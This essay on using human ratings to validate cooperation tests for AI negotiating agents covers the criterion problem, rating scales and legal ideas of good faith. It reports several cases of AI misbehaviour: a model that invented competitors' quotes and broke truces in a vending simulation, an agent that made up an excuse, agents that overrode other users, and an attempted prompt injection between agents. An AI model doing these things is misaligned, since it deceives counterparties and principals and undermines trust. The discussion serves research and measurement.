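# Human ratings of how cooperatively AI agents behave, used as outcomes for validating cooperation tests

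## Ratings as the outcome a cooperation test should predict

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It can look up information, write messages, make offers and close deals. Now that firms let agents bargain with suppliers and customers, researchers have begun to test how cooperative the agents are. Cooperative conduct here covers anything an agent does that bears on fair dealing, including whether it tells the truth, makes concessions, keeps agreements and considers the other side's needs. A cooperation test is of little use unless its scores predict how the agent will behave later, when someone could lose out. Checking this requires a record of the later behaviour, and one way to get it is to have people rate whether the agent bargained fairly and in good faith. The raters can be the principal,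 the people who dealt with the agent, or outsiders who read the transcript.

Many cooperation tests consist of games from behavioural economics. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran 41 language models through six of them. In one, Weakest-Link, ten players each choose an effort between 0 and 10, and each earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. If all ten choose 10, everyone earns 10, but if one drops to 0, the other nine lose 10 each, so choosing a high effort means trusting the others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 38 games and stresses the importance of testing whether behaviour in games carries over to dealings in ordinary language with real money at stake.

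### Forty purchasing agents

Suppose a company runs 40 purchasing agents, which differ in their underlying model or their instructions. All 40 take a cooperation test, and each comes out with a score. Afterwards each agent negotiates with several human sellers over the price and delivery date of, say, office chairs, and every seller rates the agent from 1 to 7 on how fairly it dealt. The score on the games is the predictor, the measure whose worth is in question. The average rating is the criterion, the later outcome that the predictor should forecast. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the two across the 40 agents:

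r = covariance of scores and ratings ÷ (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of ratings)

It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the scores are no help, at least not along a straight line.

A correlation of .40 would be an ordinary result. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the American military tests recruits, illustrates a correlation of this size with a hypothetical table of 400 people. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 do unacceptable work, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. But 2 of the low scorers do superior work, so the test predicts differences between groups much better than it predicts how any one person will perform. With only 40 agents, the estimate would also be imprecise, since an observed correlation of .40 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .10 to .63.

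All of this assumes that ratings are the right outcome to predict. The company has the invoices, so it is fair to ask why it should also collect ratings from the sellers.

### What a price leaves open

Price, payoff, joint gain, and whether the parties reached a deal or kept it are objective results because recording them requires no judgment. They are cheap to collect, and an agent's charm doesn't affect how they are recorded. But a low price doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent may have worked out that the seller cared more about a late delivery than about money, and accepted one in exchange for a lower price. The seller may have needed to clear a warehouse that week or may have bargained poorly, or the agent may have lied.

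Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives an idea of how much an agent gains by trading with a weaker one. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, and in some runs each employee was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Some of that gap may come from differences in the goods sold, but Opus agents also did better when the same item sold more than once. They got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. An agent that got good prices there might simply have traded with many Haiku agents.

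Deceit also happens, though it is harder to measure in money. The safety-testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance doesn't show how the model treated its suppliers and rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, against two for GPT and one for Kimi. The invented quotes are the clearer example of misconduct, since customers may gain when a truce over prices is broken.

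Players can also get similar results while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player knowing only what the chips were worth to themselves. They then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents. In the intermediate version of the game, the humans reached 59 per cent of the best attainable total gain and the language model agents 62 per cent. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but the difference in how the players bargained matters more here. GPT-4o made cautious, conceding offers that the other GPT-4o agents mostly accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer and were rejected more often. Purpose-built statistical agents, which made self-interested offers and were often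 rejected, achieved the highest gains, at 74 to 80 per cent. Ranking these players by total gain would therefore reveal very little about how accommodating they were.

Sellers are worth asking for ratings because they sat through the negotiation, saw the offers arrive, and can tell stonewalling from a refusal with a reason behind it.

### The criterion problem

Psychologists who use tests to select employees have found it far easier to build a good test than to find a good measure of what the test should predict. They call this the criterion problem.

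The standard cautionary example, which the National Research Council retells, comes from the Second World War, when the American armed forces used psychological tests to choose air crews. The tests were good at predicting who would finish training. When the Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores, every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 24 per cent in the highest. Captain John Jenkins, who led the Navy's aviation psychologists, wanted to know whether tests also predicted performance in combat. His team asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

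The nominations are a close precursor of the sellers' ratings, since in both cases people judge someone whose conduct they have had to live with. The tests may have failed because they measured only an aptitude for flying lessons, or because the pilots named their friends, and the data do not settle which. Men who reached the Pacific had also already passed training, so most of the weakest scorers were missing from the comparison, which tends to lower a correlation. Jenkins concluded in a 1946 article, "Validity for What?", that a criterion takes as much work to construct as a test does.

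After the war, supervisors' ratings became the most common criterion outside the military because they were inexpensive, easy to get, and plausible to clients. Measurement experts distrusted them all along, and by the National Research Council's account, decades of redesigned rating forms brought no dramatic gain in precision. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, recounts that psychologists also faulted alternatives such as sales and production records for covering only part of the job and for varying with working conditions that the worker could not control. She adds that the argument never ends because a test can be checked against a criterion, but there is generally nothing further to check the criterion against.

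The complaints are about either criterion contamination, where the criterion varies because of something other than what it should capture, or criterion deficiency, where it leaves out part of what matters. Both problems affect ratings and objective results.

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, gives an example of a contaminated rating in which a supervisor rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The same thing can happen if the company tells its sellers which purchasing agents did well on the games. The test will then seem to predict good conduct when it has only predicted how sellers rate agents they know scored well. A price is contaminated when it reflects a weak counterpart's concessions, as in the Haiku deals. A price or a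 bank balance is also deficient, because it doesn't show how the agent obtained it, including whether the agent invented quotes. A rating has much the same deficiency if the seller never finds out that a quote was invented.

*Project Deal* may provide a second example of a deficient rating. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, although Haiku agents did measurably worse on price. Anthropic suggests that the losing side may not notice the disadvantage. It could also be that a difference of a couple of dollars on second-hand goods isn't unfair, or that opposite complaints averaged out to about 4, since both ends of the scale mean unfair. Participants also rated the deals rather than the agents' behavior.

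With AI agents, as with pilots, a test can look good or bad depending on the criterion. Kumar and colleagues put their 41 models to work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget, and had another language model score the reports. Models that chose high effort in the Weakest-Link game wrote reports that scored higher for accuracy but lower for completeness and quality. In a second game, where players draw on a common pool, models that took more for themselves wrote reports that scored higher for quality and lower for accuracy. This second result should be read cautiously, because both coefficients change sign for a near-identical game with penalties, as often happens when a regression includes two overlapping predictors. Still, anyone who validated a game against only one of the three outcomes could have misjudged it, and none of the outcomes measured how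 the agents treated others.

### What goes into a rating

Psychologists have built elaborate models of how a rater arrives at a number; Gottfredson mentions one that Wherry and Bartlett published in 1982. For the purchasing agents a crude one is enough:

rating = a × conduct + b × result + c × style + rater's own tendency + error

Conduct is what the agent did that bears on fair dealing. Result is what the rater got out of the negotiation, which for a seller is mainly the price. The two overlap because concessions affect prices, so b is the effect of the result when conduct is the same. For example, a seller who ends up with a thin margin through bad luck may mark down an agent that did nothing wrong. Style is how the agent wrote, polite or curt, fluent or clumsy, regardless of content. The rater's own tendency is how a seller rates agents in general. Some give everyone a 6, some never go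 above 4, and some resent dealing with software. Error is whatever would change if the same seller rated the same negotiation on another day. The weights a, b and c are how much the rating changes when conduct, result or style changes by one standard deviation.

Researchers validating a cooperation test want a rating that reflects only a × conduct. Even that term is limited, because a seller can react only to conduct they noticed.

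The model also shows when the unwanted terms do harm. Put every quantity on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose too that the company assigns sellers to agents at random and tells them nothing about test scores, so that, chance aside, neither the sellers' habits nor their errors can line up with the scores. Then the validity coefficient splits into three pieces:

r = a × r(test, conduct) + b × r(test, result) + c × r(test, style)

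Let a be .6, b .3 and c .4. A test that correlates .5 with conduct, and not at all with result or style, gets a validity coefficient of .6 × .5 = .30. A test that correlates .75 with style, and not at all with conduct or result, gets the same coefficient, .4 × .75 = .30. A cooperation test in which the agents chat before each move could easily resemble the second test, by rewarding the same pleasant prose that sellers enjoy.

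The National Research Council points out that contamination is most serious when the contaminating factor correlates with the predictor. A factor that doesn't correlate with the predictor only weakens the observed correlation between test and ratings. The test that correlates .5 with conduct correlates only .30 with the ratings because result, style, habit and error all add variation that it cannot predict. Pure error is the least serious of these. Gottfredson notes that, given adequate samples, a noisy criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a precise one, only with smaller weights, but forty agents are too few to rely on this.

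### Fair, effective and likeable

Two other qualities are easy to mistake for cooperative conduct. One is how effectively an agent serves its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mainly examines whether agents in procurement advance their principals' economic interests, and compares their behavior with what a rational bargainer would do in theory. By that standard, an agent can create value, give it to the other side, or destroy it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

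An agent that concedes too much will look very cooperative to the sellers while failing the company that sent it. If the company validated its test on sellers' ratings alone, it might select agents that give in too easily. An agent can deal fairly and still be firm, for example by refusing to pay more than $80 a chair, giving the true reason, and keeping its word on everything it agrees to. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, list the value a negotiator claims, the value both sides create, and the counterpart's subjective value (roughly, how the other side feels about the dealing) as separate outcomes. They expect that the persona that does best on one may do poorly on another, though their article sets out a research programme and reports no experiment on this point.

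The other quality is being liked. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played a simple computer game with agents that could move about and collect coins but not speak. Any coin earned its collector a point, and taking a coin of the other player's colour took two points from that player. In the last of three experiments, which changed the payoffs so that nobody could lose points, people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence explained about 24 per cent of the variation in that choice, while their own score explained about 10 per cent. The effect of the ratings came from warmth, as rated competence had no detectable effect on the choice. In the two earlier experiments, people preferred the agents they thought less competent.

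Liking an agent is therefore distinct from both the result and respect for the agent's ability. In this game, liking did track conduct, since agents trained to give weight to the other player's reward seemed far warmer than selfish ones. But these agents couldn't communicate in words, so people could judge their warmth only by what they did. A language model can also seem warm because of how it writes. Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting an agent's warmth in its prompt, for example at 50 out of 100. The company's 40 purchasing agents could differ on that setting while making the sellers exactly the same offers.

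## Asking about fairness, good faith and cooperation

A seller who is asked whether a purchasing agent dealt fairly must first decide whether the question is about the price, how the two sides reached it, or the agent's honesty. Suppose a seller of office chairs has to empty a warehouse by Friday and would accept anything above $60 a chair, while the company buying them would pay up to $100. The company's agent is courteous, answers every question truthfully, offers $62 and refuses to go higher. The seller accepts, and so gets $2 of the $40 a chair that the two sides had to share, while the company gets $38.

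On a scale from 1 to 7, a seller who knew all this might rate the price 2 and the agent's honesty 6. Suppose a second agent invents a rival quote but settles at $80, an even split. A seller who found out about the invented quote might rate the price 6 and the agent's honesty 2. Both agents average 4, and either one could score higher on a single question about fair dealing.

That question mixes at least five things. Fair terms concern who gets what, and people can judge them by different standards. An even split would put the price at $80, but if similar chairs sell for $63 elsewhere, $62 is close to the going rate. Fair procedure concerns how the sides reached the terms, including whether each could make its case and whether the other listened. Honesty means avoiding both false statements and true ones that mislead. Good faith means sincerely trying to reach an agreement and then keeping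 to it. Helpfulness means doing more for the other side than the agent is obliged to, such as sending a lorry to meet the Friday deadline. The agent that paid $62 does well on procedure, honesty and good faith, does badly on terms if the standard is an even split, and was not particularly helpful.

### Good faith in law

Good faith is the hardest of the five to define. Legal definitions are useful here because courts also have to judge conduct after the event. American contract law imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing on anyone who performs or enforces a contract, though MacMahon (2015) calls its meaning "notoriously unclear". In *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, Eisenberg (2018) describes a test with subjective and objective parts: a party must have believed that its conduct was proper, and must also meet objective tests. The legal scholar Robert Summers held instead that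 good faith has no general meaning of its own and serves to rule out various kinds of bad faith. According to Feinman (2014), the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, adopted Summers's analysis.

Examples of bad faith are easier to list. LexisNexis' *The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing*, a practice note for lawyers, lists inventing a dispute, asserting a reading of the contract that one doesn't believe, and falsifying facts. In one of its examples, a lender may cancel a loan if it finds an environmental study unacceptable. Canceling when the study found no problems could be a breach. A purchasing agent that rejected sound chairs as defective because the market price had dropped would be doing much the same.

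This duty begins only once there is a contract. For the bargaining itself, labour law is a better model, because it requires American employers and unions to bargain in good faith. A decision in the online archive of California's farm-labour board (ALRB, 2018) quotes a federal court's 1943 formula, "an open mind and a sincere desire to reach an agreement". Neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty for most private employers, also allows hard bargaining, as long as the employer is seeking an agreement in good faith (*Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*). A union can breach the duty too, for example by reaching an agreement and then refusing to sign it (NLRB, *Collective bargaining*).

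Tribunals can't observe whether a party wants to reach agreement, so they infer it from all of the party's conduct, at the bargaining table and away from it. They look especially for surface bargaining, where a party negotiates with no intention of agreeing. The law firm Proskauer describes a hospital that wanted to replace binding arbitration with non-binding mediation, even for dismissals, which was a retreat from its earlier proposals. The hospital kept up this and other such demands over 14 months of negotiations, and a court agreed with the NLRB that this was surface bargaining. Withdrawing one of the proposals didn't help the hospital, because it did so only after the union had filed a charge.

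The NLRB may infer bad faith when an employer's proposals, taken together, would strip employees and their union of much of their protection, but it doesn't judge whether a particular proposal is acceptable. Some acts breach the duty to bargain whatever the party's overall attitude. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not change terms still under negotiation without first consulting the union, even though the NLRB had not found that the employer's conduct as a whole showed bad faith.

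By these standards, the agent that paid $62 acted in good faith. An agent did not act in good faith, however polite it was, if it kept the seller talking for two weeks to get a quote when the company had already chosen another supplier. A company buying chairs usually has no legal duty to bargain in good faith with every seller it approaches, so the legal tests serve here only as definitions.

### Questions a seller can answer

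Critics of the whole-conduct test have wanted to replace it with duties that anyone can check, such as supplying relevant information and making reasonable counterproposals. Such duties are also easier to rate when the negotiator is an AI agent. A seller asked whether a language model sincerely desired an agreement may end up answering a question about the nature of language models. The seller can much more easily say whether the agent refused to confirm a price it had accepted.

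| Conduct that counts as evidence of bad faith | Question for the seller |
|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying relevant information | Did the agent refuse, or keep putting off, an answer you needed to make an offer? |
| Going back on earlier proposals | Did the agent withdraw anything it had already offered? What reason did it give? |
| Changing terms still under negotiation | Did the agent act on any term before you had agreed to it? |
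| Refusing to sign what the sides agreed | Did the agent refuse to confirm in writing anything it had accepted? |
| Falsifying facts | Did the agent tell you anything that you know to be untrue? What was it? |
| Inventing a dispute | After the deal, did the agent make a complaint that had no basis? |
| Bargaining with no intention of agreeing | Did the agent keep asking for better offers without responding to yours? |

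Every question needs a "can't tell" option, since a seller who never saw the rival quote cannot know whether it existed. A yes doesn't prove bad faith. An agent may withdraw an offer because freight costs have just gone up, so the second question includes the reason. The last question is the weakest, because an agent with no authority to agree to anything would look much the same as one that was only collecting quotes.

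Terms and helpfulness need their own questions. The seller doesn't know that the company would have paid $100, so they can't judge the split, but they can say how the price compares with what such chairs usually sell for. Two-sided scales like the one in Anthropic's *Project Deal* suit only this question about terms. For helpfulness, the seller could say whether the agent did anything it didn't have to do, and if so, what.

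### The Subjective Value Inventory

Negotiation researchers already have a standard questionnaire, but Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, designed it to measure subjective value, meaning the social, perceptual and emotional consequences of a negotiation for the people in it. They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators to recall two recent negotiations and list everything that had mattered to them. Half the participants listed nothing about the tangible terms of the deal. Coders sorted the answers into 20 categories, from money to saving face.

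Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted 40 cards, two for each category, into piles of similar items. An analysis of these piles gave four clusters. Curhan and colleagues wrote more than 60 draft questions on these clusters, tried them on 141 business students, and kept the best four for each cluster. The resulting structure fitted answers from another 272 students better than a single overall factor did.

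Negotiators answer the 16 questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions about the outcome include how satisfied they are with what they got and whether they feel they "lost". The questions about the self include whether they lost face and whether they kept to their principles. The questions about the process include whether the counterpart listened to their concerns and whether the process was fair. The questions about the relationship include whether the negotiation made them trust the counterpart and whether it built a good foundation for the future.

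Few of the 16 questions are about what the other side did. The process questions come closest, but one of those asks how easy it was to reach agreement. None covers whether the counterpart told the truth or kept its word, and four are about the rater's own behaviour, pride or sense of competence. That suits the purpose, which was to find out what people gain from negotiating besides the tangible terms. Curhan and colleagues point out that a negotiator may be pleased with a benefit that is admittedly unfair. Similarly, a seller who believed an invented quote could give top marks throughout. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft found in *The objective value of subjective value* (2010) that subjective value predicts whether people want to negotiate with the same counterpart again, so it is still worth knowing about, but a high score is poor evidence of honest conduct.

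The inventory's first validation study also gives some evidence that people can distinguish between kinds of fairness. After negotiating the transfer of some recycling equipment, 104 business students completed the inventory and four existing scales on the fairness of the allocation, the procedure, the personal treatment and the explanations. Fair allocation correlated most strongly with feelings about the outcome (.62), and fair procedure with feelings about the process (.67). But fair explanations, which were expected to correlate most strongly with feelings about the process, correlated about equally with feelings about the process (.65) and the relationship (.66). Among the 272 students, the process and relationship parts of the inventory correlated at .83, perhaps partly because a general impression of the counterpart influenced both.

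In *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, Urmi and Baten (2026) measured both conduct and experience as 50 pairs of people negotiated a job offer by chat. One coder labelled every turn as cooperative, positional or neutral. A second coder labelled a fifth of the turns and agreed closely, with a kappa of .9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Halfway through, one person in each pair learned that their alternative to a deal had changed. People whose own messages became more positional after this point reported lower subjective value, after allowing for their own score and the pair's joint score. A low mark on the inventory may therefore reflect the rater's own behaviour, or the counterpart's, since people tend to become more positional when the other person does.

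The rater can also be a model. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and other models from 2024 haggle over goods from online classified ads and then answer all 16 questions, including the one about losing face. It is hard to say what a model's answer to that question measures, and that answer cannot replace asking the seller.

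### Scales for teamwork with AI

Two newer questionnaires come closer to measuring how cooperative an agent seems. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed the Perceived Cooperativity Scale for judging an agent after a single interaction, and the Teaming Perception Scale for the sense of being a team, which may build up over several interactions. Raters answer from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Both scales have an identically worded version for human partners, so researchers can compare ratings of AI and human partners.

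The cooperativity scale is based on eight traits of a good partner in joint work, such as openness about intentions, reliability and responsiveness to direction. It yields one score, and the table below sorts its items into three groups only to make them easier to read.

| Scale | Statements, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Cooperativity: communication | The agent could tell me its status, made its aim clear, kept me informed about its actions, adapted its communication to the situation, and could point out the most important information |
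| Cooperativity: joint work | The agent could detect difficulties, knew enough of my goals, could take or hand over the initiative, and tried to solve problems that came up |
| Cooperativity: responsiveness and reliability | The agent could react to outside guidance, could use information I shared, and was predictable and dependable; I could influence how it went about things |
| Teaming: team | We were a team, worked together towards a goal, and supported each other |
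| Teaming: self | I contributed to the common goal, supported the agent, and put my own goals aside for it |
| Teaming: partner | The agent contributed to the common goal, supported me, and put its own goals aside for me |

The researchers dropped a fifteenth cooperativity item because it fitted poorly with the rest. It was about whether the agent could recognise that the two partners had different approaches to the goal, and no other item on that scale dealt with a difference between the partners.

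They tried the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which partners share a single score, cannot see their own cards and must rely on limited hints from each other. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for rewards). The mean cooperativity ratings were 4.1 for the human partners, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the reinforcement-learning program. The students found out whether their partner was human after playing but before rating, which may have widened the small gap between the human partners and the rule-based program.

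Teaming scores were in the same order, at 4.5, 4.3 and 3.3. On the part about their own contribution, however, the students rated themselves about equally highly whoever they played with (means of 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6).

In the second study, 182 people corrected errors in encyclopaedia articles with four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. One version simply helped, another also supplied sources, a third also simplified the text without being asked, and a fourth failed to help. In the third study, 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip and charging planner on the cooperativity scale only, because the planner has too little agency to count as a teammate.

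Across these samples the cooperativity scale had an average internal consistency of about .93, which means that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. It doesn't measure whether two people rating the same agent would give it similar scores. The ratings correlated on average .74 with perceived competence and .57 with perceived warmth. Attig and colleagues expected the stronger correlation with competence, since they set out to measure how capable an agent is as a partner as well as how it behaves in practice. This complicates using the ratings to validate a cooperation test, because a capable agent could score well however it treated the other side. The researchers also warn that people filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, which can inflate correlations. They have not yet linked the scores to objective measures such as task performance or error rates.

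Both scales suit people and agents with shared goals better than those with opposed interests. Hanabi players had little confidence in their answers on whether the partner had put its own goals aside, presumably because both players wanted the same thing. The statement makes more sense between a buyer and a seller, but a purchasing agent that put the company's goals aside for the seller would have failed its principal. So would an agent whose approach the seller could easily influence, though to a lesser degree. Since Attig and colleagues designed the scales for teamwork, no item covers lying, broken promises or sham negotiation. An agent that kept a seller informed, responded to requests and sorted out a delivery problem could also invent a rival quote without losing points.

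### Choosing a format

Researchers can ask raters about the same subject in several ways. The simplest is an overall scale, such as asking a seller "How fairly did the agent deal with you, from 1 to 7?" This takes seconds to answer and can capture conduct that nobody thought to list. But each seller decides what "fairly" means, and the question doesn't tell sellers to disregard the price or the agent's pleasant manner.

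Behaviour-anchored items keep the rating scale but describe the behaviour that earns some of the scores. For honesty, a 1 might be "made a false statement that affected your offer", a 4 "said something true but misleading", and a 7 "answered truthfully or openly declined to answer". The 7 includes declining to answer because an agent that won't reveal its top price is bargaining hard and hasn't lied. Anchors make it more likely that two sellers mean the same thing by a 4, but some behaviour doesn't fit them, such as when an agent answers nine questions truthfully and lies on the tenth. They will probably add only a little precision, since decades of redesigning workplace rating forms added little.

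With an incident checklist, like the questions drawn from the law above, the seller only reports whether something happened. Researchers can often check the answers against the transcript, and a rare but serious act doesn't get lost in an average. But most answers will be no. If three of the company's 40 agents invent quotes, the other 37 get the same score on that item, and its correlation with the cooperation test depends on those three agents. Adding up the items spreads the scores out, but also makes a late reply count as much as an invented quote unless someone weights the items.

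In a paired comparison, a seller who has dealt with two agents says which of them dealt more fairly. The combat pilots made similar comparisons when they named the men they would and wouldn't fly with, and Curhan and colleagues' business students did so when they rated three former counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. The format removes the effect of a seller's tendency to rate everyone alike, such as giving everyone a 6, because that tendency applies to both agents, but it doesn't remove the effects of price and style.

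To turn the choices into scores, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a value θ:

P(seller picks A over B) = e^θA ÷ (e^θA + e^θB)

If A's value is 1 higher than B's, sellers should pick A about 73 per cent of the time. Forty agents make 780 pairs, but sellers don't have to judge them all, provided that the comparisons connect every agent to the rest, directly or indirectly. The scores are only relative, so one agent will come top even if all 40 invent quotes. The company would therefore need a checklist as well.

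## What principals, counterparts and observers can judge

Whichever format researchers choose, people in different roles can rate the same agent honestly and still disagree. In the earlier example, an agent bought chairs for $62 when the seller would have accepted $60 and the company would have paid $100. The company's purchasing manager sees a price far below budget and is delighted. The seller remembers a polite agent that wouldn't budge, and doesn't know that the company could have gone $38 higher. A student paid to read the transcript, with both limits printed at the top, can work out that the seller got a twentieth of the gain.

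### The principal

The principal knows the agent's instructions, the budget and the purpose of the purchase, so they can spot mistakes that nobody else would. Anthropic reports that in Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An outsider reading that negotiation would not have noticed the mistake.

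Two other agents in the same market arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One of the agents apologised for a slow reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. The employee it represented could have seen immediately that this was false, but a stranger on the other side would have had no reason to doubt it.

But the employee would have had to read the exchange. The agents in Project Deal never checked back with anyone once trading began, and a company that uses 40 purchasing agents to save time is unlikely to read all their transcripts. Most principals will see only the deal and perhaps the agent's summary of how it came about.

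Relying on that summary is risky because people can adopt an agent's view without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. The study involved data analysis rather than negotiation, and its agents argued honestly. Still, a purchasing manager who asks the agent whether $80 was the best price available may judge the agent by its own arguments.

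Principals may also overlook harm to other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users whose separate agents had to share something, such as a budget or the money for a group food order. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Nobody rated the agents because the users were simulated, but a real user who received the lunch they ordered would have had little reason to complain about their agent.

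### Tactics that people authorise

Principals want a good deal, but they may limit how roughly an agent treats the other side to get one. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) drew up a list of 17 tactics and asked people whether they would authorise each one, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The table gives the average ratings from 741 American online workers in their first study.

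| Kind of tactic | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far beyond what you hope to settle for | 5.18 |
| Withholding information | Hiding your real bottom line | 5.09 |
| Positive emotion | Getting the other side to think the agent likes them | 4.87 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating how attractive your alternatives are | 3.69 |
| Negative emotion | Expressing anger to extract concessions | 3.40 |

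The agent that paid $62 bargained hard and hid its limit, and both kinds of tactic score above 5. Its principal would probably reward it for behavior the seller might call unfair. Neither tactic amounts to bad faith by the legal standards described earlier, so here the principal's rating may be a better guide to good faith than the seller's. But misrepresentation averages only a little below the midpoint of 4, which suggests that a fair number of people would tolerate lying. A company therefore can't count on its managers to mark down an agent that invents a rival quote, even when they find out.

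People may also be more lenient towards an agent than towards themselves. Mell and colleagues asked some participants to imagine negotiating in person and the rest to imagine programming an agent to do it. Those who imagined programming an agent scored 4.17 on a scale of deceptive tactics, compared with 3.86 for the others, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scale combines misrepresentation with withholding information and showing negative emotion, so the gap may have little to do with lying. Earlier work by de Melo and colleagues suggested the opposite, as people programmed agents to treat others more fairly than they did when acting directly. Both findings could be right, because someone might tell an agent to aim for an even split and still let it bluff.

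Among people who imagined negotiating in person, those who considered themselves more experienced were more willing to deceive. Experience made no clear difference among people who imagined programming an agent, and novices in that group were nearly as permissive as more experienced people.

All of these people were answering a hypothetical question, whereas *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) had people negotiate before answering. Each of 225 participants spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with a scripted program that was either tough or fair, and either nice or nasty in manner. The tough programs opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, but they never lied. They averaged 36.6 points and their human opponents 24.7, while the fair programs averaged 32.1 and their opponents 30.1. The combined total hardly changed (61.3 against 62.2), so toughness mostly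 moved points from the counterpart to the principal. Manner had no effect on the points.

Before and after the negotiation, participants said which tactics they would authorise. Those who faced a tough program became more willing to authorise misrepresentation, going from 3.63 to 4.09, while those who faced a fair one went from 3.96 to 3.84. The groups started a third of a point apart, so some of the change may be regression to the mean, which weakens the evidence. If the effect is real, though, a purchasing manager who has just dealt with a stubborn supplier may forgive a lie that would have annoyed them the day before.

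One remedy is to have principals write down, before the negotiation starts, which tactics they allow. Anthropic has explored a similar idea, in which users would sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. The company has also asked law firms how lawyers handle much the same conflict between looking after a client's interests and keeping the result fair.

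Toughness seems to help less with language models than it did with the scripted programs. In Project Deal, sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less than others. People chose these instructions themselves, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. In a later experiment with books, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网. A principal who rewards toughness may therefore be rewarding behavior that annoys sellers and earns the company little.

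### The counterpart

A seller dealing with an AI agent sees its every offer, delay and change of position. The agent's behavior also affects sellers directly, so they have good reason to notice when it wastes their time. But they want both a high price and decent treatment, and will find it hard to judge how they were treated separately from the price they got.

A seller doesn't know the agent's limit or instructions, whether the rival quote exists, or whether the agent is stringing along ten other sellers. So the seller can't tell whether the agent is being stubborn or following orders. If the company has ordered all its agents to stop at $62, the seller will attribute the refusal to go higher to the agent.

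Raters can credit or blame an agent for behavior that its principal requested. In Project Deal, a participant named Rowan wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, who would be much happier if he could get the item he was bargaining for. The agent played the part, wiping away a tear, and talked the price of a broken folding bike down from $75 to $65. Anyone who took this for a ploy to win pity would have blamed the agent for Rowan's idea. Another participant, Mark, wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so his agent might have received credit that belonged to him. Such instructions contaminate the ratings a company uses to validate a cooperation test, unless every agent gets the same ones.

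When the seller also uses an agent, the seller no longer sees the conversation and, like the buyer's principal, sees only the deal. Some of the worst conduct would then be invisible. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that in one of them an agent tried to extract private information from the other by prompt injection (inserting text designed to make a model depart from its instructions). If the seller's agent revealed the $60 minimum in this way, the seller would see only a disappointing price.

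### The observer

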